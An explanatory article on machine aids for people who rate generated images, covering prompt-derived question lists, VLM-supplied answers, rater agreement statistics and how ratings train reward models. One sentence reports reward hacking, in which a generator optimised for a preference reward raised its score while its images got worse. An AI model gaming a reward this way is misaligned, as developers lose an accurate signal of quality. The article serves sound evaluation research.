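# Machine aids for human raters of generated images: checking prompt fidelity and locating artifacts

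## What image raters judge and where machine aids enter

A text-to-image generator is a model that makes a picture from a written description, the prompt. Developers pay or ask people, called raters, to judge the pictures. A rater reads the prompt, looks at one image or two side by side, and records a score or a choice between the two, sometimes also marking the picture itself. Developers use these judgements to rank and train generators. Some now also give raters machine help, such as a checklist drawn from the prompt or a map of suspicious regions. This help could make raters more accurate, but it could also mislead them, since the model that supplies it makes mistakes and may share some of them with the generator.

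### Fidelity, artifacts and appearance

In an invented example, the prompt is "three red mugs on a wooden shelf, a hand reaching for the left one". The image has lovely lighting and shows two red mugs and one orange mug on a wooden shelf, with a six-fingered hand reaching for the mug on the right.

Prompt fidelity is how closely the image matches the prompt, regardless of how good it looks. Here the generator got the number of mugs, the shelf and the reaching hand right, but it made one mug the wrong colour and put the hand on the wrong side. The sixth finger is an artifact, which is a visible defect or implausibility regardless of what the prompt says. Aesthetic quality covers composition, colour and light, and judging it depends more on taste than on the prompt.

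An image can easily improve on one of these qualities without improving on the others. Repainting the orange mug and moving the hand to the left would make the image match the prompt, but the extra finger would remain. If only the finger were removed, the image would be free of artifacts but still fail the prompt. Neither repair would change the lighting.

Many rating tasks nevertheless ask for one number. *COMFYCLAW* (2026) instructs raters to combine prompt alignment, aesthetics and image quality into a single score from 1 to 5, where a 2 means notable misalignment or notable quality issues. If the mug image gets a 2, the score doesn't show whether the rater objected to the orange mug or to the hand. Other researchers collect these judgments separately. *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) collected four scores per image, plus marks on faulty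 regions and prompt words.

Some evidence suggests that overall ratings measure prompt fidelity poorly. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2026) had more than 40 AI researchers compare pairs of images on six attributes and overall. The overall rating correlated strongly with every attribute except object adherence, which is roughly whether the image contains what the prompt asked for. Parthasarathy et al. suggest that people may not care much about object adherence. Another possible explanation is that both images in most pairs contained the requested objects, so object adherence rarely affected the overall rating. Under either explanation, a developer who wants to know whether requested objects are missing should ask raters about that directly.

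Another difficulty is that raters overlook artifacts. *TIQA* (2026), a study of text inside generated images, warns its raters that such images "often look high-quality, but may contain unnoticeable artifacts" and tells them to zoom in on small lettering after a first look at normal size.

### Scores, comparisons and agreement

A rater who sees one image usually scores it on a Likert scale, an ordered set of options from worst to best, most often numbered 1 to 5. A rater who sees two images picks the better one or declares a tie. Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, note that comparison is easier for raters and tends to give more consistent answers, but an image can win simply because the other is poor. They chose single-image scores for that reason, even though the data would be noisier.

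How noisy is a matter of inter-rater agreement, and the usual measure is Krippendorff's alpha. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the disagreement that the raters actually show and D_e is the disagreement one would expect if chance had produced their answers. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0.

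His smallest worked case has two observers, Meg and Owen, who each give a 0 or a 1 to ten items. They match on six items and differ on four, so D_o is 0.4. Between them they wrote fourteen 0s and six 1s. D_e is the probability that two values drawn at random from those twenty differ, which is 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or about 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4/0.442, or about 0.095. It is this low despite 60 per cent agreement because, with so many 0s, two people who answered at random would have matched nearly as often.

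For scores on a scale, the calculation can weight each disagreement by its squared size, so that a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. In another of Krippendorff's cases, the same answers give 0.743 when he treats the values as unordered categories and 0.849 when he treats them as points on a numerical scale. Social scientists commonly rely on data at 0.8 or above and draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.8.

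Much rating of generated images looks weak by that convention, but for years papers rarely reported the agreement figures needed to see this. Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 papers on text-to-image generation and found that 20 included human evaluation. Four of those disclosed how many ratings each image received, and none reported agreement between raters.

They then ran a pilot with 200 image-caption pairs, half of them real photographs, to see how much the wording of the options matters. (They call prompt fidelity "alignment", and they call realism, or how much an image looks like a real photo, "fidelity".) Alpha for prompt fidelity was 0.07 with vague labels such as "Matches just slightly" and 0.26 with labels that refer to discrepancies, such as "Has a few minor discrepancies". Sharper wording raised alpha for realism from 0.18 to 0.39.

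Screening the raters also helped. With the sharper labels, Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who held the platform's "Masters" qualification reached 0.44 on prompt fidelity and 0.53 on realism. A loosely screened group reached 0.10 and 0.11 and worked about twice as fast. That group rated the realism of generated images at 3.81 out of 5, compared with 2.65 from the Masters. At least in this pilot, careless rating both added noise and inflated the generator's scores.

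Reporting has since improved in some papers. *KnowVis* (2026) used three independent raters, trained and tested beforehand, and reports an alpha of 0.7172. All three raters chose the same score 57% of the time. In *TerraVis* (2026), raters first judged whether an image visibly violated how the world works, then scored it from 1 to 5. Alpha for the scores was 0.686 on one set of prompts and 0.513 on another.

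Raters may also disagree because the form of the question does not suit the fault they are judging. Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, asked six specialists to judge artifacts in the same images in two ways. Agreement (alpha) was 0.39 when they scored each image from 1 to 5 and 0.82 when they painted over the faulty regions with a brush. However, the brush figure compares only how much of the image each person painted, so two raters who covered equal areas in opposite corners would count as agreeing.

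### Why raters can agree and all be wrong

Alpha does not measure whether raters' answers are correct. Krippendorff lists the reproducibility of a coding procedure separately from its accuracy, which one can measure only against a trusted standard. Suppose every rater glances at the mug image, sees mugs, a shelf and a hand, and wrongly answers "yes" when asked whether the hand is reaching for the left mug. If they also agree on the other images in the batch, and some of those answers are "no", alpha is 1.

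Shared errors need a common cause, such as hurried work, a small screen, or an instruction that everyone misreads in the same way. A machine aid can also be a cause. If two raters judge ten images by copying the aid's answers, and the aid is wrong on four, each rater is right 60% of the time but their alpha is perfect. A rise in agreement after raters start using an aid therefore doesn't by itself show that the ratings improved, because the raters may only be relying on the same source.

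Testing accuracy requires images whose faults someone has established independently, either by inspecting the images carefully or by planting the faults. This is feasible for details such as the colour of a mug or the number of fingers, but beauty has no independently correct answer, so agreement between raters is close to the best measure available.

### How ratings become a generator's habits

The simplest use of ratings is to rank generators. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, ranked images from six generators on 100 prompts and counted how often each generator beat the others. The totals ranged from 74 to 507 wins.

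Training needs far more judgements than people can supply one at a time, so developers usually train a reward model, a model that predicts ratings. Xu and colleagues had raters score images and then rank between four and nine of them for each prompt, which yielded 136,892 pairs with a better and a worse image. Their reward model f takes a prompt T and an image and returns one number. For each pair, training reduces

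loss = −log σ( f(T, better) − f(T, worse) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that the rater preferred the first image. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If the better image leads by 2, the loss drops to about 0.13; if it trails by 2, the loss is about 2.13. The model thus learns to score highly whatever raters chose, for whatever reason they chose it. Xu and colleagues then adjusted the generator itself so that its images earned higher scores.

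A rater might compare the mug image with a drab picture in which all three mugs are red and a normal hand reaches left, and prefer the mug image for its lovely lighting. The record holds only the preference. If many raters do the same, the reward model rewards lighting and gives little weight to colour or position, and the generator comes to routinely make the errors that raters overlooked. The problem would remain without a reward model. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) includes experiments that use human feedback directly as the reward, where a rater's oversight would also directly affect training.

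Individual preferences are noisy. Two of Xu and colleagues' annotators agreed on about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Many votes average out this noise but do not correct a bias that most raters share. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 5 million votes from Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare images blind. They describe such preference rewards as "largely blind" to properties that these votes seldom reflect, such as whether every requested object is present. Optimising for the reward alone also led to reward hacking, in which the score keeps rising while the images get worse.

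### Where aids enter

An aid is machine output that a rater sees before or during the judgement, but the rater still decides. The main kinds of aid follow, with what each would show for the mug image if it worked correctly.

| Aid | What the rater sees | On the mug image |
|---|---|---|
| Question list | Yes/no questions that a language model derives from the prompt | "Are there three mugs?" "Are all the mugs red?" "Is the hand reaching for the left mug?" |
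| Machine answer | The answer that a vision-language model (VLM), which takes in images and text and replies in text, gives to each question | Yes, no, no |
| Misaligned keyword | A mark on a prompt word whose content is missing from the image or appears wrongly | Marks on "red" and "left" |
| Artifact heatmap | A map over the image of where a model expects people to see artifacts | A bright patch on the fingers |
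| Misalignment heatmap | A map over the image of where it departs from the prompt | Patches on the orange mug and around the hand |

None of the three questions is about fingers, because the prompt doesn't mention them. A rater who worked only from the list could answer every question carefully and still miss the most obvious defect in the picture.

The same method can also run without human raters, as an automatic metric. Ban and colleagues had a language model turn 10,000 prompts into 182,000 questions, had a VLM answer them, and used the share of favourable answers as a training reward. In *DynT2I-Eval* (2026), by contrast, human raters received a checklist of the prompt's separate requirements and then chose image A, image B or a tie. The two checklists are similar, but a wrong answer from the VLM goes directly into the reward, whereas a rater with a checklist can still look at the image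 and object. How often raters do object has to be measured, because it can't be inferred from a metric's accuracy when it works alone.

Apart from Krippendorff's arithmetic, the agreement figures above come from people who rated generated images, mostly without aids. Eldesokey and colleagues directly compared rating with and without an aid, though a simpler one than those in the table. Their raters judged whether images showed particular landmarks, artistic styles, or named characters and products. Without help, they answered "unsure" 63% of the time. When an automatic search placed three reference images beside the generated one, that fell to 2.5%, so the aid clearly made raters more willing to answer. Alpha also rose, from 0.47 to 0.57, but the uncertainty ranges around the two figures overlap heavily, so the gain in agreement is doubtful. The comparison did not measure whether the new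 answers were correct, and reference images of the wrong building would also have made the raters more decisive.

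## Question lists generated from the prompt

Researchers first built question lists for automatic metrics, and some later gave them to human raters. Most of the evidence on question quality therefore comes from work on metrics.

### From TIFA to the Davidsonian Scene Graph

*TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to write the whole list in a single call, guided by 15 worked examples. GPT-3 picks out the elements of the prompt (nouns, verbs, adjectives and other short phrases), sorts each into one of 12 categories such as colour, counting or activity, and usually writes two questions about it. For "A photo of three dogs", "three" gives "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?", the latter with the options 1 to 4. The image's score is the share of questions for which a VLM's answer matches the prompt.

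GPT-3 sometimes wrote poor questions, so Hu and colleagues added a filter. A second model, UnifiedQA, answers each question from the prompt text alone, and the filter keeps the question only if the two models' answers match. People who checked 1,000 of the remaining questions judged only 7 unreasonable, for instance because none of the options was correct.

That check covers one question at a time, so it can't detect duplicates within a list. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "A chair in the corner on a boat". TIFA's list for this prompt has five questions, including "is there a chair in the corner?" and "is the chair in the corner?", as well as "is this a boat?" and "what type of vehicle is this?". Two of the five are redundant, and an image with the chair in the wrong place loses two points for one mistake. "Is there a chair in the corner?" also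 combines two facts, so if the answer is no, the chair may be missing or may be somewhere else.

The Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG), named after the philosopher Donald Davidson, is meant to avoid these faults. Each question should be atomic, meaning that it is about only one fact. The list should cover everything in the prompt and nothing else, without duplicates. If one question presupposes another, it should be asked only after the other has been answered.

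A language model builds the list in three steps. First, it turns the prompt into tuples, short records of single facts. Tuples for entities, such as a mug, and for features of the whole image, such as bright lighting, have one part. Tuples for attributes have two (the property and the thing that has it), and tuples for relations have three (the relation and the two things it connects). Then the model rewrites each tuple as a question whose answer is "yes" if the image is faithful. Finally, for each tuple, it lists the other tuples that must be true for the question to make sense. Cho and colleagues used a separate call for each step because this left room for more than 20 worked examples per step, compared with fewer than 10 when one call did everything.

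### The list for the mug prompt

Here are the same steps, worked by hand, for the prompt "three red mugs on a wooden shelf, a hand reaching for the left one". The last column gives the correct answers for the flawed image described earlier, which has an orange mug and a six-fingered hand reaching for the mug on the right.

| No. | Tuple | Question | Depends on | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
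| 1 | Entity: mugs | Are there mugs? | none | Yes |
| 2 | Count: mugs, three | Are there three mugs? | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | Colour: mugs, red | Are all the mugs red? | 1 | No |
| 4 | Entity: shelf | Is there a shelf? | none | Yes |
| 5 | Material: shelf, wooden | Is the shelf wooden? | 4 | Yes |
| 6 | Relation: on, mugs, shelf | Are the mugs on the shelf? | 1, 4 | Yes |
| 7 | Entity: hand | Is there a hand? | none | Yes |
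| 8 | Relation: reaching for, hand, mug | Is the hand reaching for a mug? | 1, 7 | Yes |
| 9 | Position: the mug it is reaching for, left | Is the hand reaching for the left mug? | 8 | No |

The image scores seven out of nine, or 0.78, and the two "no" answers show what went wrong. Question 9 is atomic only because it follows question 8. Once a rater has confirmed that the hand is reaching for a mug, the rater only has to check which mug it is.

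An image might get the mugs and the shelf right but have no hand. The answer to question 7 is then no, so the rater skips questions 8 and 9. DSG counts skipped questions as "no", which gives six out of nine, or 0.67. Cho and colleagues also tried leaving skipped questions out of the count, which would give six out of seven, or 0.86. The first rule lowers the score more for a missing object than for a wrong colour, as most people would probably want, but the size of the drop also depends on how many details the prompt attaches to that object.

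Without the skipping rule, a model may give contradictory answers. In one of Cho and colleagues' examples, a VLM answered that an image contained no car and then that the car was playing soccer. Human raters are unlikely to do this, but they still need a way to respond to a question about something that isn't there. Cho and colleagues let their raters mark such questions as invalid. Eldesokey and colleagues' rating interface disables a question when the rater answers "no" to the one it depends on.

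### How well the 2023 lists matched the prompts

To test DSG, Cho and colleagues had human experts write tuples for TIFA prompts and then compared the generated questions with them:

precision = questions that match an expert tuple / all questions

recall = expert tuples that a question matches / all expert tuples

On 30 prompts that experts checked by hand, precision was 92.2% and recall was 100%. The generated questions covered everything the experts had written down, but about one in thirteen had no counterpart in the experts' tuples. When GPT-3.5 did the matching on all 160 prompts, precision was 98.3% and recall was 96.0%.

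Many of those extra questions were harmless. For "A table topped with bags of luggage and purses", DSG generated a question about whether the purses were on the table, which the experts had treated as implicit. For a prompt about giraffes "in their enclosure", it produced a less useful question about whether the enclosure belonged to the giraffes.

The experts also judged 96.5% of DSG's questions atomic and 97.5% unique, compared with 78.5% and 65.4% of TIFA's. All the dependencies in the 30 prompts were valid.

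These results are good, but the test was easy. TIFA's prompts average about ten words, and a longer prompt gives a model more chances to drop a detail. The model's worked examples also came from manual annotations by the same team, so they showed the conventions the experts would use to judge its output. The figures are for language models from 2023, so they are weak evidence of how often a current model would err.

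### One call, and a checklist for raters

By 2026, Eldesokey and colleagues had returned to generating the questions in a single call. They give a recent language model such as GPT-5 the prompt and a taxonomy of skills ranging from counting to weather. For each skill the prompt requires, the model returns the relevant phrase, a question, the question's type (presence, property or relation) and the questions it depends on. For the mug prompt, one record would link the word "red" to the skill "colour" and the question "Are all the mugs red?", which depends on there being mugs.

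The skill tag also determines how raters answer. They answer yes or no for counts and positions, grade artistic styles by comparison with reference images, and mark each word of lettering separately.

Eldesokey and colleagues say that one call gives more consistent output than separate calls, the reverse of what Cho and colleagues found three years earlier. The claim is plausible, since newer models need fewer worked examples, but Eldesokey and colleagues give no figures for it. A developer who adopts the method would be wise to check some lists by hand for missing and invented questions.

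*DynT2I-Eval* builds each prompt and its checklist from the same parts, so it doesn't have to take a finished prompt apart. Its software samples a subject, a constraint such as a count or a spatial relation, and a supporting detail such as the lighting, and a language model turns these into a prompt. Human raters who compared pairs of images with this checklist were told to ignore style and consider only whether the images met the visual constraints.

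*DynT2I-Eval*'s checklists are short for the prompts they cover, averaging 4.6 items for prompts of about 57 words. TIFA's benchmark averages about 4.2 yes/no questions for prompts of about ten words. One *DynT2I-Eval* prompt describes a recycling bin with the word "recycle" printed "in white letters". Its checklist has an item on whether the word is visible but none on whether the letters are white. Another item covers whether the materials look realistic, which is not in the prompt.

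A checklist looks complete, so a rater under time pressure may stop at its last item, though raters could still read the prompt and notice black letters. The VLM that judged the same pairs also received the checklist, so both could miss the same error, and their exact agreement on 84.67% of 150 pairs wouldn't reveal it. The study had no group that worked without a checklist, so it doesn't show how the checklist changed the raters' choices.

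### Prompts that are hard to turn into questions

Some prompts yield questions that are well formed but hard to answer. If the prompt had asked for elegant mugs, the list would include "Are the mugs elegant?", which is atomic and faithful to the prompt, but raters would disagree about the answer. Cho and colleagues found that, for prompts from real users, raters disagreed about whether an image was "highly detailed" and couldn't reliably judge whether it was "8k". They argue that a list should leave out details that nobody can verify by eye. That makes the list more reliable but leaves part of the user's request unrated, so it may be better to move such words to a separate graded question. Hu and colleagues avoided some of the difficulty by removing abstract prompts and prompts with rare words from the collections they drew on.

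Negation is easier to handle, provided that the question includes it. For "a street with cars but no pedestrians", Eldesokey and colleagues give the question "Are there no pedestrians in the scene?". If the question were "Are there pedestrians?" and "yes" still counted as success, an image with pedestrians would pass. Even the correct version is ambiguous when people answer it, because a rater who says "no" may mean that there are no pedestrians. "Is the street free of pedestrians?" is harder to misread.

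Prompts also imply things they don't state. DSG tells its language model not to produce tuples for anything the prompt doesn't explicitly describe, which keeps out invented requirements but leaves the implied ones to the rater. Eldesokey and colleagues add an implied count when they turn "a photo of a cat" into "Is there exactly one cat in the image?". That is a reasonable reading, although some users would accept an image with two cats.

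A question can also imply more than it states. Cho and colleagues describe a prompt for a sign that says "no dogs". When asked whether the sign said this, the VLM answered yes, but the human raters answered no because they took the question to mean that the sign should say only "no dogs". If extra words count as an error, the question has to include "only".

Landmarks raise a different problem, because raters may need to know the place to answer the question. One prompt in Cho and colleagues' benchmark asks for the nine leftmost moai, the stone statues of Easter Island, at a site called Ahu Tongariki. Most raters can count nine statues, but few could tell whether the site is the right one. Reference images made the raters in Eldesokey and colleagues' study far more willing to answer such questions, as described earlier, but those raters found yes or no too rigid for judging resemblance. Agreement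 (alpha) was 0.64 with a graded scale and 0.57 with yes or no, but the difference is well within the uncertainty of the two figures. Raters without an art background still struggled to judge styles.

### What the list leaves out

None of the nine questions is about the sixth finger. The list depends only on the prompt, so it is the same whatever image the generator produces. Every answer would be the same if the hand had five fingers or a sleeping cat were on the shelf.

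Writing better questions doesn't help with this. DSG's rules forbid questions about anything outside the prompt, so "Does the hand have five fingers?" would count as an error and lower DSG's precision. The 100% recall means the questions covered the prompts, not everything that can go wrong in an image.

A list can catch extra copies of things the prompt requested. A fourth mug would fail question 2, and a second hand would fail if the list included a question requiring exactly one. But the list has no question about the cat, because the prompt didn't request one.

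Ignoring the sixth finger is correct when measuring only prompt fidelity. Hu and colleagues told their human raters to disregard image quality, count the prompt elements that were missing or wrong, and score the image from 1 to 5 based on that count. An image gets a 4 if at most two elements, and at most a third of the total, are wrong. The mug image has two wrong out of nine, so it would get a 4 despite the extra finger. A developer could mistake that 4 for a rating of the whole image.

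The realism items in *DynT2I-Eval*'s checklists might catch some artifacts, but they combine artifacts and prompt fidelity in one judgement, so an image that matches the prompt exactly but has odd-looking materials could lose to a less faithful one.

### Adding an open question

The list could end with an open question such as "Is anything else wrong with this image?", which would give the rater somewhere to report the finger and the cat but may not help the rater find them. Unlike "Are all the mugs red?", the open question doesn't indicate where to look or what to look for, and a hurried rater can simply answer "no".

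The nearest evidence comes from two experiments by Eldesokey and colleagues in which people rated generated images, though neither used a question list with an open question at the end. In the earlier brush experiment, raters painted over whatever looked defective, without a list of faults to look for. Raters differed widely on 62.2% of images when they scored them from 1 to 5, and on none when they used the brush.

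That contrast probably makes the brush look better than it is, because the brush figure again reflects only how much each rater painted. Raters counted as differing widely only if they were at least 40% of the scale apart, and most artifacts are too small to produce such a gap. Eldesokey and colleagues also note that their method doesn't fully capture missing objects or parts. When a finger is missing, for example, raters have nothing to paint over.

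The other experiment concerned text inside images. Raters marked each requested word as right or wrong, and they could also mark the gaps between words and at either end, to report text that nobody had asked for. The score is

max(0, correct words − gaps with extra text) / requested words

If a sign should read "OPEN 24 HOURS" and reads "OPEN OPEN 24 HOURS", all three words are correct and one gap contains extra text, so the score is 2/3. If gaps weren't scored, it would be 1. Agreement was 0.89 with this method and 0.63 when raters gave a single yes or no for the whole text. But the method introduced separate word checks and gap checks together, so the improvement can't be credited to the gap checks alone.

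The gaps work because a line of text has only a few places where an extra word can appear, and the rater can check each one. A picture has no such list of places, and it contains many unrequested things that nobody minds, such as the wall behind the shelf. Reporting all of them would take a rater too long.

Two narrower questions would probably work better than one open one. Developers could ask raters whether anything looks physically wrong, naming hands, faces and lettering as places to check, and then whether the image contains anything that conflicts with the prompt or that the prompt's writer would want removed. If developers record both answers separately from the question list, raters can report a sixth finger without lowering the fidelity score. These experiments did not test whether raters would find more faults this way.

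## Showing raters a model's answers to the questions

Besides giving raters a list of questions, a developer can have a VLM answer each one, so that the rater of the mug image sees nine answers beside the nine questions and can accept or change them. Eldesokey and colleagues included this option in their rating interface. A language model fills in the answers beforehand, and the interface labels them as coming from AI. The option is meant to speed up rating, but they don't report whether it does or how it affects the ratings. Most of the evidence below therefore comes from VLMs that answered alone, and the rest from a review task that used mostly ordinary images.

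### Text answers and probabilities

A VLM writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. For "Are all the mugs red?" it might give "no" 0.55 and "yes" 0.40. Software that needs a text answer usually takes the most likely token, so it records "no", just as it would if "no" had a probability of 0.98. Reading the probability instead distinguishes the two cases.

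Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, argue for using probabilities. Their metric, VQAScore, doesn't use a question list at all. It inserts the whole prompt into one fixed question:

VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, "Does this figure show '[prompt]'? Please answer yes or no.")

They point out that splitting a prompt into questions can lose its meaning. For "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily", DSG produced the question "is the someone happy?", but it's unclear which person this refers to.

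VQAScore isn't much help to a rater, though. A score of 0.3 for the mug image would suggest that something is wrong, but the rater would still have to find the orange mug and the misplaced hand. A probability for each item on the list is more useful.

The two approaches perform similarly as automatic metrics, and which one does better depends on the model and the test images. Chen, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Modal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators*, compared them on three open VLMs. Separate questions correlated better with human ratings for two of the models (0.61 against 0.52, and 0.59 against 0.50), and the whole-prompt question correlated better for the third (0.68 against 0.61).

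### When "no" is the right answer

Most metrics of this kind assume that "yes" is always the correct answer. Ramos, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *DEPICT*, show how badly this can go wrong with negation. Their method has the VLM answer each question twice, once from the image and once from the prompt alone, and scores how far the two answers agree:

agreement = P(yes from image) × P(yes from prompt) + P(no from image) × P(no from prompt)

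The earlier prompt asked for a street with cars but no pedestrians. If the question is "Are there pedestrians?" and the image correctly shows none, the VLM might give "yes" 0.05 and "no" 0.95 from the image, and 0.03 and 0.97 from the prompt. A metric that uses the probability of "yes" as the score gives this correct image 0.05. The agreement score is 0.05 × 0.03 + 0.95 × 0.97, or about 0.92. On a test of negated prompts, with the same VLM, accuracy was 19% using the probability of "yes" and 88% using the agreement score.

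An aid for raters can have the same fault. If the prompt excludes pedestrians, "no" is the correct answer to "Are there pedestrians?", but it can look like an error when all the other "no" answers on the list mark errors. The interface could avoid this by showing whether each answer matches the prompt.

If the VLM gives "yes" and "no" similar probabilities from the prompt alone, the prompt probably doesn't settle the question. Ramos and colleagues give such questions little weight, but a developer could instead remove them before raters see the list. For the mug prompt, "Are the mugs ceramic?" would probably be removed.

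### Showing a confidence or a reason

Raters could also be shown the probability of each answer, so that they can spend more time on the doubtful ones. This works only if the VLM is well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with a probability of 0.9 are right about nine times in ten. The correlations above don't establish this, because a model's scores can rank images in the right order even when the model is far too confident about all of them. A developer can check calibration by collecting a few hundred answers, grouping them by stated probability and counting how many in each group are right. Checking colours, counts and lettering separately would be sensible, since a model may be overconfident about only one of them.

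A simpler signal is an "unsure" answer. Eldesokey and colleagues instruct the VLM to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" in their automatic version of the rating task. When raters see the model's answers, an "unsure" leaves them to answer the question without a suggestion.

The VLM can also give a reason for its answer. In *Presence Is Not Faithfulness* (2026), which examines whether generators draw metaphors literally, a VLM chooses the answer that the visible evidence best supports and adds a short rationale. For the mug image, a useful reason would be "the hand is reaching for the mug on the far right", because the rater can check that part of the image. But a VLM that misreads the image can write an equally fluent reason for the wrong answer, so reasons could make errors more convincing as well as easier to catch.

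### Answering a question and verifying an answer

A rater who sees a question with the model's answer already selected can finish without looking at the image. For example, a rater who has to answer "Is the hand reaching for the left mug?" without a preselected answer needs to find the hand and the mugs before choosing. If "yes" is already selected, the rater only has to decide whether to object.

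How much time raters save by checking a model's answer instead of entering their own depends on the question. If the answer is long, such as a transcription of a shop sign, checking it is quicker than typing it. A yes/no answer takes one click either way, so a suggested "yes" could save time mostly by shortening the rater's look at the image, which is the rater's main contribution.

A rater can also save time by checking only the questions the VLM answered "no". Suppose there are 100 questions, 20 of them about details the generator got wrong, and the VLM answers "no" to 12 of those 20 and to 4 of the other 80. The VLM is right on 88 questions. A rater who checks only the "no" answers looks at 16 questions, dismisses the 4 false alarms and misses 8 of the 20 errors.

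The two kinds of machine error therefore have different effects. A wrong "no" costs the rater a glance, but a wrong "yes" gives the rater no reason to look. An overall accuracy figure doesn't distinguish them, so a developer should ask how often the VLM answers "yes" when people answer "no". (How often raters accept wrong suggestions is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

### Where machine answers have matched people's

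To check the VLMs behind TIFA, Hu and colleagues had people answer 1,029 of its questions about 126 generated images. Two people answered each question without seeing a suggested answer, and a third settled disagreements. People mostly gave the same answers (alpha = 0.88). Five VLMs matched the human answers 76.1% to 84.5% of the time.

When mPLUG, the best of the five models, gave an answer that counted against an image, an mPLUG error was the cause in less than 25% of cases. Those answers would therefore be worth checking for a rater. The figure doesn't cover errors in the image that mPLUG missed.

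Cho and colleagues collected human answers for a broader set of prompts, including long captions, prompts with lettering and prompts from real users. mPLUG's answers matched the human ones 72.1% of the time. PaLI, a larger Google model, had the highest agreement of the three models they tested, at 73.8%, but its agreement varied greatly with the type of question.

| What the question is about | PaLI's match with human answers (2023) |
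|---|---|
| Part of an object | 84.6% |
| Colour | 83.6% |
| Whole object | 82.6% |
| Spatial relation | 78.3% |
| Action | 70.3% |
| Count | 67.4% |
| Material | 59.1% |
| Shape | 53.9% |
| Style | 21.1% |
| Lettering | 13.7% |

Some of the low figures reflect questions that people can't answer consistently either, such as whether a shape is "roundish". Raters can usually read lettering, but PaLI almost always answered "yes" to questions about it if the image contained any text, whether or not the words were right.

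The same lean towards "yes" appears in the total scores. Across three generators, PaLI's answers gave scores of 80 to 84%, while human answers gave 59 to 66%. On prompts with lettering, Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 83.7% with PaLI's answers and 50.8% with human answers. To produce that gap, PaLI must have answered "yes" where people answered "no" on at least about a third of these questions.

An accuracy of 73.8% is also only about 11 points higher than a program would get by always answering "yes". People answered "yes" to about 63% of the questions, averaged over the three generators, so such a program would match them that often without looking at the images. On the mug list, it would get seven of the nine answers right but miss both errors.

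PaLI broadly reproduced the human ranking of the generators. Cho and colleagues conclude that VLMs were good enough to compare generators on concrete features but not yet reliable on particular details. Raters who see machine answers use them to check those details.

These models are now old. When Ramos and colleagues replaced VQAScore's 2024 model with a newer one, VQAScore's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.55 to 0.63 on one collection of images and from 0.48 to 0.61 on another, but fell from 0.70 to 0.66 on a third.

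The best recent evidence broken down by question type comes from Eldesokey and colleagues, who compared automatic and human scores for each skill. The automatic scores came from two small open VLMs, Molmo2-8B and Qwen-3.5-9B, and from ChatGPT-5. Correlations were moderate to strong for most factual skills, and Qwen did about as well as ChatGPT-5 despite being far smaller. Correlations were poor for camera terms (such as a macro close-up) and for aesthetic quality. The results for objects and spatial arrangement showed limits in counting and in scenes with several objects.

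The match on lettering had improved to moderate, with the VLMs judging each word separately. Eldesokey and colleagues note that automatic methods often fail when correct words overlap with gibberish, while people can still pick out the correct words. This is a good reason to leave lettering to the rater, or at least to show no machine answer for it.

Correlations can also mislead here. If a VLM passed too many images from every generator by the same margin, its scores could still correlate perfectly with human scores. A developer of an aid needs something closer to Cho and colleagues' table, made with current models and with wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers counted separately.

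### A review in which people agreed on 98% of items

Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, had people verify a model's answers on a large scale. The 540 images came from existing test sets and were mostly photographs, charts and documents rather than generated images. For each image, the VLM Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four questions with proposed answers, using different material for each. The questions were much harder than "Is there a shelf?" because they were meant to test whether VLMs really use the image.

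Reviewers saw the image, the question and the proposed answer. They marked the answer correct or incorrect, recorded how confident they were and supplied a correction where needed. Two or three people reviewed each item. Software then grouped answers with the same meaning and chose the answer from the largest group, breaking ties in favor of confident corrections.

| What Gemini worked from, besides the image | Answers changed | Reviewers gave the same mark | Alpha |
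|---|---|---|---|
| The original question | 118 of 540 (21.9%) | 98.1% | 0.91 |
| Sub-questions written in one pass | 63 of 540 (11.7%) | 98.3% | 0.86 |
| The original question and sub-questions from a chat | 64 of 540 (11.9%) | 98.5% | 0.85 |
| Nothing else | 231 of 540 (42.8%) | 98.3% | 0.86 |

The corrections show that reviewers didn't approve everything. But the figures in the last row are hard to reconcile. Agreement of 98.3% means an observed disagreement (D_o) of 0.017, and with an alpha of 0.86 the disagreement expected by chance (D_e) must be about 0.017/0.14, or 0.12. D_e would have that value if reviewers marked only 6 or 7% of answers incorrect. If they had marked 42.8% incorrect, the same agreement would have given an alpha of about 0.97.

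Singla and colleagues don't explain the difference. Reviewers may have rewritten many answers they had marked correct, perhaps to tidy the wording. If so, Gemini was wrong less than 42.8% of the time, and the correction rates can't be used as error rates.

Even without this puzzle, the agreement wouldn't show how carefully people checked. Raters who rely on an aid can agree perfectly and share its errors, even if they reject some of its answers. Suppose Gemini gets 12 of 100 answers wrong, 6 of them obviously. Two reviewers who only glance at each image may both reject those 6 and accept the other 94. Their alpha would then be 1, the same as for two careful reviewers who reject all 12.

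In TIFA, people answered the questions without seeing a suggested answer and reached an alpha of 0.88, almost the same as the 0.86 that Singla and colleagues report over all their items. The two studies' questions and images differ too much to compare the methods directly, but similar alphas can clearly come from quite different tasks.

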